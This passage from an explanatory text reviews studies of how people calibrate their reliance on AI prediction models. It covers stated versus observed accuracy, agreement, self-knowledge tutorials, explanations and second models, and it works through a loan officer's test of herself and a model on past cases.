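The score changed how much people followed the model, but there was no sign that it helped them choose when to follow it. Lu and Yin found similar patterns in later cases whether the model was right or wrong. The extra reliance on the 80% model was also unwarranted, since all four models gave identical predictions on the last 10 cases, though participants had no way of knowing this.

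### When an accurate model disagrees

When the model had scored 50%, early agreement made little difference to how often people switched to its answer. When it had scored 80%, people switched less often if it had agreed with them more. The effect of agreement differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.029), but the drop in switching in the 80% group was not significant by itself (p = 0.166). People rated the 80% model as more competent and reliable when it had agreed with them more, but they didn't follow it more.

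Lu and Yin suggest self-doubt as an explanation. Participants learned the model's score but not their own. Someone who disagreed with a model on half the cases and then learns that it was right 80% of the time may conclude that she is bad at the task and start deferring to the model.

The formula for independent errors supports this explanation. If a person knows the model's accuracy b, she can work out her own accuracy a:

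a = (agreement − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1).

If the model is right 80% of the time, agreeing with it on 80% of cases implies that she is always right, and agreeing on 50% implies that she is right half the time. If the model is right only 50% of the time, the denominator is zero and she can't infer her own accuracy from agreement. So agreement should affect self-doubt only when the model is accurate, which is when switching seemed to depend on agreement.

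In this experiment, though, the self-doubt would have been misplaced. The majority answer was right on 14 of the 20 early cases whichever model a participant saw. The table shows what someone who always gave the majority answer would have found by checking each disagreement.

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements in 20 cases | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, often agrees | 4 | 3 | 1 |
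| 80%, often disagrees | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 50%, often agrees | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 50%, often disagrees | 10 | 3 | 7 |

When they disagreed with people, the accurate model that often agreed was right three-quarters of the time, and the accurate model that often disagreed was right 60% of the time. If anything, people should have switched more readily to the one that often agreed.

With two possible answers, exactly one side is right in every disagreement, so

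share of disagreements the model wins = 1/2 + (b − a) / (2 × disagreement rate).

The share is above one half whenever the model is more accurate than the person. The officer therefore needs her own score as well as the model's to decide whose answer to prefer by default.

### How far to trust a score

A model that gets 40 out of 50 cases right scores 80%, but luck affects that number. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 67% to 89%. Lu and Yin's scores came from only 20 cases. Sixteen right out of 20 is compatible with 58% to 92%, and 10 out of 20 with 30% to 70%, so the ranges overlap. With 400 right out of 500, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%.

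Testing the model on more cases helps only if they are the kind the officer will use it for. The uneven model described earlier was right on 95% of the cases she was sure about and 55% of those she was unsure about. On a test with 40 sure cases and 10 unsure ones, it would score about 87%. That figure would badly mislead her if she consulted the model only when unsure, because it would then be right only about 55% of the time.

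Developers usually state a model's accuracy on *held-out data*, cases kept out of training, but users may see a different accuracy in practice. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied how people combine the two. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. Some read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set, and others read nothing about its accuracy. After 20 cases, everyone learned their own score and that the model had been right on 80% of those cases.

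Before that screen, people followed the model more if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switch fractions. After the screen it still had an effect, but it explained only 1.4%. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%. The stated figure still affected how much people relied on the model after they saw it get all of the first 20 cases right, but had no significant effect after they saw it get only 55% right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and this wider gap affected reliance even when the observed accuracy was 55%. Whatever the stated accuracy, people relied on the model more when they had seen it get more cases right.

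How much weight people should give 20 cases depends on the results. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against a stated accuracy of 90%. The same model would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20. Someone who sees a score that low should suspect that the new cases differ from the ones the developers used, and rely on the observed score instead of the stated accuracy. Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model because it did badly on the first few cases they saw.

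In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Higher confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but it did not reliably make them follow the model more. The accuracy they observed had a larger effect on what they did, even though it came from a small number of cases. Rechkemmer and Yin describe this as potentially irrational, but a model's confidence can also be badly calibrated, so people had some reason to prefer its record.

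### Showing people how good they are

In the first experiment by Yin and colleagues, only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model on the first 20 cases. After seeing their own score and the model's, people followed the model more in all ten groups, including those whose model had done worse than its stated accuracy. This suggests they compared the model's score with their own more than with its stated accuracy. But every participant saw the scores, so some of the rise could have come from spending longer with the model.

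Explaining a model's score more clearly may not help people who don't learn their own score. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) gave 281 people a loan prediction task and tried to make a stated accuracy of 75% easier to grasp by comparing it with something familiar. The analogies did not improve people's reliance on the system, and a follow-up with 248 people gave the same result. The researchers suspect that people understood the figure well enough but overrated their own skill at predicting loans.

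*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether a tutorial could correct such overconfidence. In the study, 249 people answered two rounds of six logic questions with help from an AI that was right about two-thirds of the time. Between the rounds, half of them took the tutorial, which gave them four more questions, showed them the correct answers and explained any mistakes. After each round, everyone guessed how many questions they had got right.

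People who overestimated their score in the first round adopted the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who guessed their score correctly. After the tutorial, the guesses of people who had misjudged their score were off by an average of 1.14 questions, down from 1.67, but their reliance on the AI did not improve overall. The table shows the results before and after the tutorial for people who first guessed too low or too high.

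| First guess of own score | Final answers right | Switched when wrong and the AI was right | Held out when right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 73% → 55% | 68% → 45% | 72% → 30% |
| Too high | 46% → 51% | 24% → 36% | 29% → 52% |

The tutorial seems to have helped overconfident people a little and harmed underconfident people considerably. None of the gains for overconfident people were significant by the researchers' strict standard, but the losses in the top row were. He and colleagues suggest that learning their true score may have made underconfident people feel superior to the AI.

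Luck is a less worrying explanation. People who do unusually well on six questions are likely to underestimate their score, and people who do unusually badly are likely to overestimate it. In the next round, both groups would tend to score closer to their normal level, with or without a tutorial. Luck could also explain why people's guesses improved, because the comparison left out everyone who had guessed correctly at first. The tests compared people with their own earlier results, not with people who had skipped the tutorial, so they can't show how much of the change the tutorial caused.

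Feedback on every case has a mixed record. In the 2026 chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who got it learned to follow accurate assistants, but in the dot experiments, people who got it still favored advisers who agreed with them. In an experiment on loan and pretrial decisions by Green and colleagues, summarized by He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, case-by-case feedback did little to improve reliance. Participants could not judge their own accuracy and did not adjust their reliance to the accuracy they observed.

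### Showing people where the model fails

An officer who trusts a model because it shares her mistakes might become more careful after seeing it fail. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI advised them, highlighting the words behind each of its judgments, and was right on eight reviews out of ten. Participants judged ten reviews, and then most did a debugging exercise, in which they looked for errors in the AI's advice and highlights on eight reviews and received feedback on each. Everyone then judged ten more reviews.

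The exercise did not make people better at estimating the AI's accuracy. Across the whole study, they thought it was right on about 5.8 out of ten reviews before and after the exercise. They may have based their estimates on how often they agreed with the AI. Their reliance figures imply that they agreed with it on roughly half the reviews before seeing its advice and on two-thirds afterward, so counting agreements would have given a similarly low estimate.

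After the exercise, people relied on the AI less, mostly in cases where they should have relied on it. They switched to its answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 30% of the time, down from 38%. They got no better at rejecting bad advice, keeping their answer 61% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, slightly less than the 64% before. Their share of right answers fell from 67% to 63%.

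The feedback may not have caused the decline, though. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback, and the changes in reliance did not differ significantly among the groups. Tiredness may also explain the decline, since the study took people an average of 51 minutes.

The choice of reviews may also have misled people. To show both strengths and weaknesses, He and colleagues chose four reviews on which the AI was right and four on which it was wrong, so its error rate was 50% in the exercise, compared with 20% in the rest of the study. A set of failures can show the officer what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but not how often it makes them.

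A short lesson on machine learning has had better results on a narrower problem. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which teaching people that a model may perform differently on different data reduced their over-reliance on the model for cases unlike those it had learned from. The officer makes this mistake when she assumes that a model which does well on ordinary salaried applicants will do as well on self-employed ones.

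### Explaining a disagreement

Lu and Yin suggest that designers explain a model's answer when it contradicts a person on a case she feels sure of, which might keep her from dismissing an accurate model too soon. They did not test this, and the results for explanations in general are not encouraging. In the logic study, half the participants saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. The highlights made no significant difference to reliance, and only 28% of the people who saw them called them helpful or very helpful.

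The kind of explanation an AI gives may affect how often people follow its wrong predictions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while making predictions with an AI's help. Explanations that showed how much each feature of a case had contributed to the prediction did not improve people's decisions and led them to follow wrong predictions more often. When the explanations instead showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, people followed wrong predictions less often and did better than either people or the AI alone.

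For the loan officer, such an explanation would show two similar past applicants, what the model had predicted for them and whether they had repaid. This would give her a little feedback on how the model performs on cases like the one in front of her, which may be why such explanations helped. But two cases are very few, and a model that is right on 80% of similar cases would get at least one of the two wrong 36% of the time.

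The study was small, and most of the participants had used machine learning often or considered themselves experts in it. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin that found the opposite: feature-based explanations did more than example-based ones to help people rely on the model appropriately. The two studies used different kinds of examples, so what the examples show may matter more than the general type of explanation.

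Lu and Yin also suggest building expert knowledge into the model so that it agrees with people on cases where they are confident and right. People would then have less reason to reject it before it can help them on harder cases. Lu and Yin add that it would be unethical to use knowledge of people's habits to push them into relying on a model blindly.

### Asking a second model

When the officer and the model disagree, she could also ask a second model. Suppose she is right on 70% of applications and each model is right on 80%, with errors independent of hers. Before she asks the second model, the first has a 63% chance of being right. How much the second model's answer should change that estimate depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. The table shows the effect when the second model gives the same answer as the first, right or wrong, on some share of applications, perhaps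 because both learned from the same data.

| Applications on which the second model simply repeats the first | First model right if the second supports it | First model right if the second supports the officer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 30% |
| Half | 72% | 30% |
| All | 63% | Never happens |

Suppose an officer disagrees with one model and checks a second. If the models are independent, she should side with whichever answer the second model supports. If the second always repeats the first, its agreement adds no evidence, and an officer who doesn't know this might give up a correct answer because she feels outvoted.

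Past cases can show how independent the models' errors are. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 4 applications in 100. If the second model repeated the first half the time, both would be wrong on about 12. How often the models agree is a less direct test, because accurate models often agree even when they make no mistakes in common.

### A check with old cases

Yin and colleagues recommend that people make their own predictions before using a model, so they learn how good they are at the task. Lu and Yin suggest letting people practice on historical cases with feedback. The officer can test both herself and the model on old loans whose outcomes the bank already knows.

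The loans should be new to both her and the model. If she remembers a borrower, or if the bank used the loan to train the model, the test will overstate her accuracy or the model's. For each application, she writes down her answer and whether she feels sure of it before she opens the model's answer. If the model is a chatbot, she keeps her answer out of the conversation. Answering first may also reduce over-reliance on the model. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju describe experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as asking people for a first answer or making them wait for the advice reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

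She should include plenty of hard cases, because she most needs help with those, and score them separately. For example, she could collect 50 applications she feels sure about and 50 she doesn't, then look up the outcomes.

| | Sure (50) | Unsure (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 3 |
| Only the officer right | 5 | 5 |
| Only the model right | 3 | 17 |

If she had only counted agreements, she would have put the model's accuracy at 70%. It was right on 85 of the 100 applications, and she was right on 75. When they disagreed on cases she was unsure about, the model was right 17 times out of 22. If they were equally good at such cases, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so she has good reason to prefer the model's answer when she is unsure. The 5–3 split on the cases she was sure about is almost no evidence of who is better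 at those.

The "both wrong" row shows the mistakes that agreement hides. If her errors and the model's were independent, she would expect about four cases in that row, so five is no cause for concern. If there were 12, she would have reason to think that they often make the same mistakes and that the model's agreement should reassure her less.

Separate scores matter because the test contains more hard cases than her usual work does. If she is unsure about only one application in five, the test results imply that she is right on about 84% of her usual applications and the model on about 86%. She would be right on about 89% if she kept her own answer when sure and took the model's when unsure, a gain that the two overall figures don't show. The real gain may be smaller, because she would be using the same 100 cases both to choose this rule and to estimate how well it works.

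A less one-sided result would take more cases to confirm. If a model is right in two-thirds of all disagreements, she needs about 70 disagreements for an 80% chance of showing that it is better than she is. At the 30% rate of disagreement in this test, that means about 230 applications.

Old loans also exclude everyone the bank turned away, so a larger sample of them can't show how well the model judges such applicants. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a few of these applicants and see who repays.
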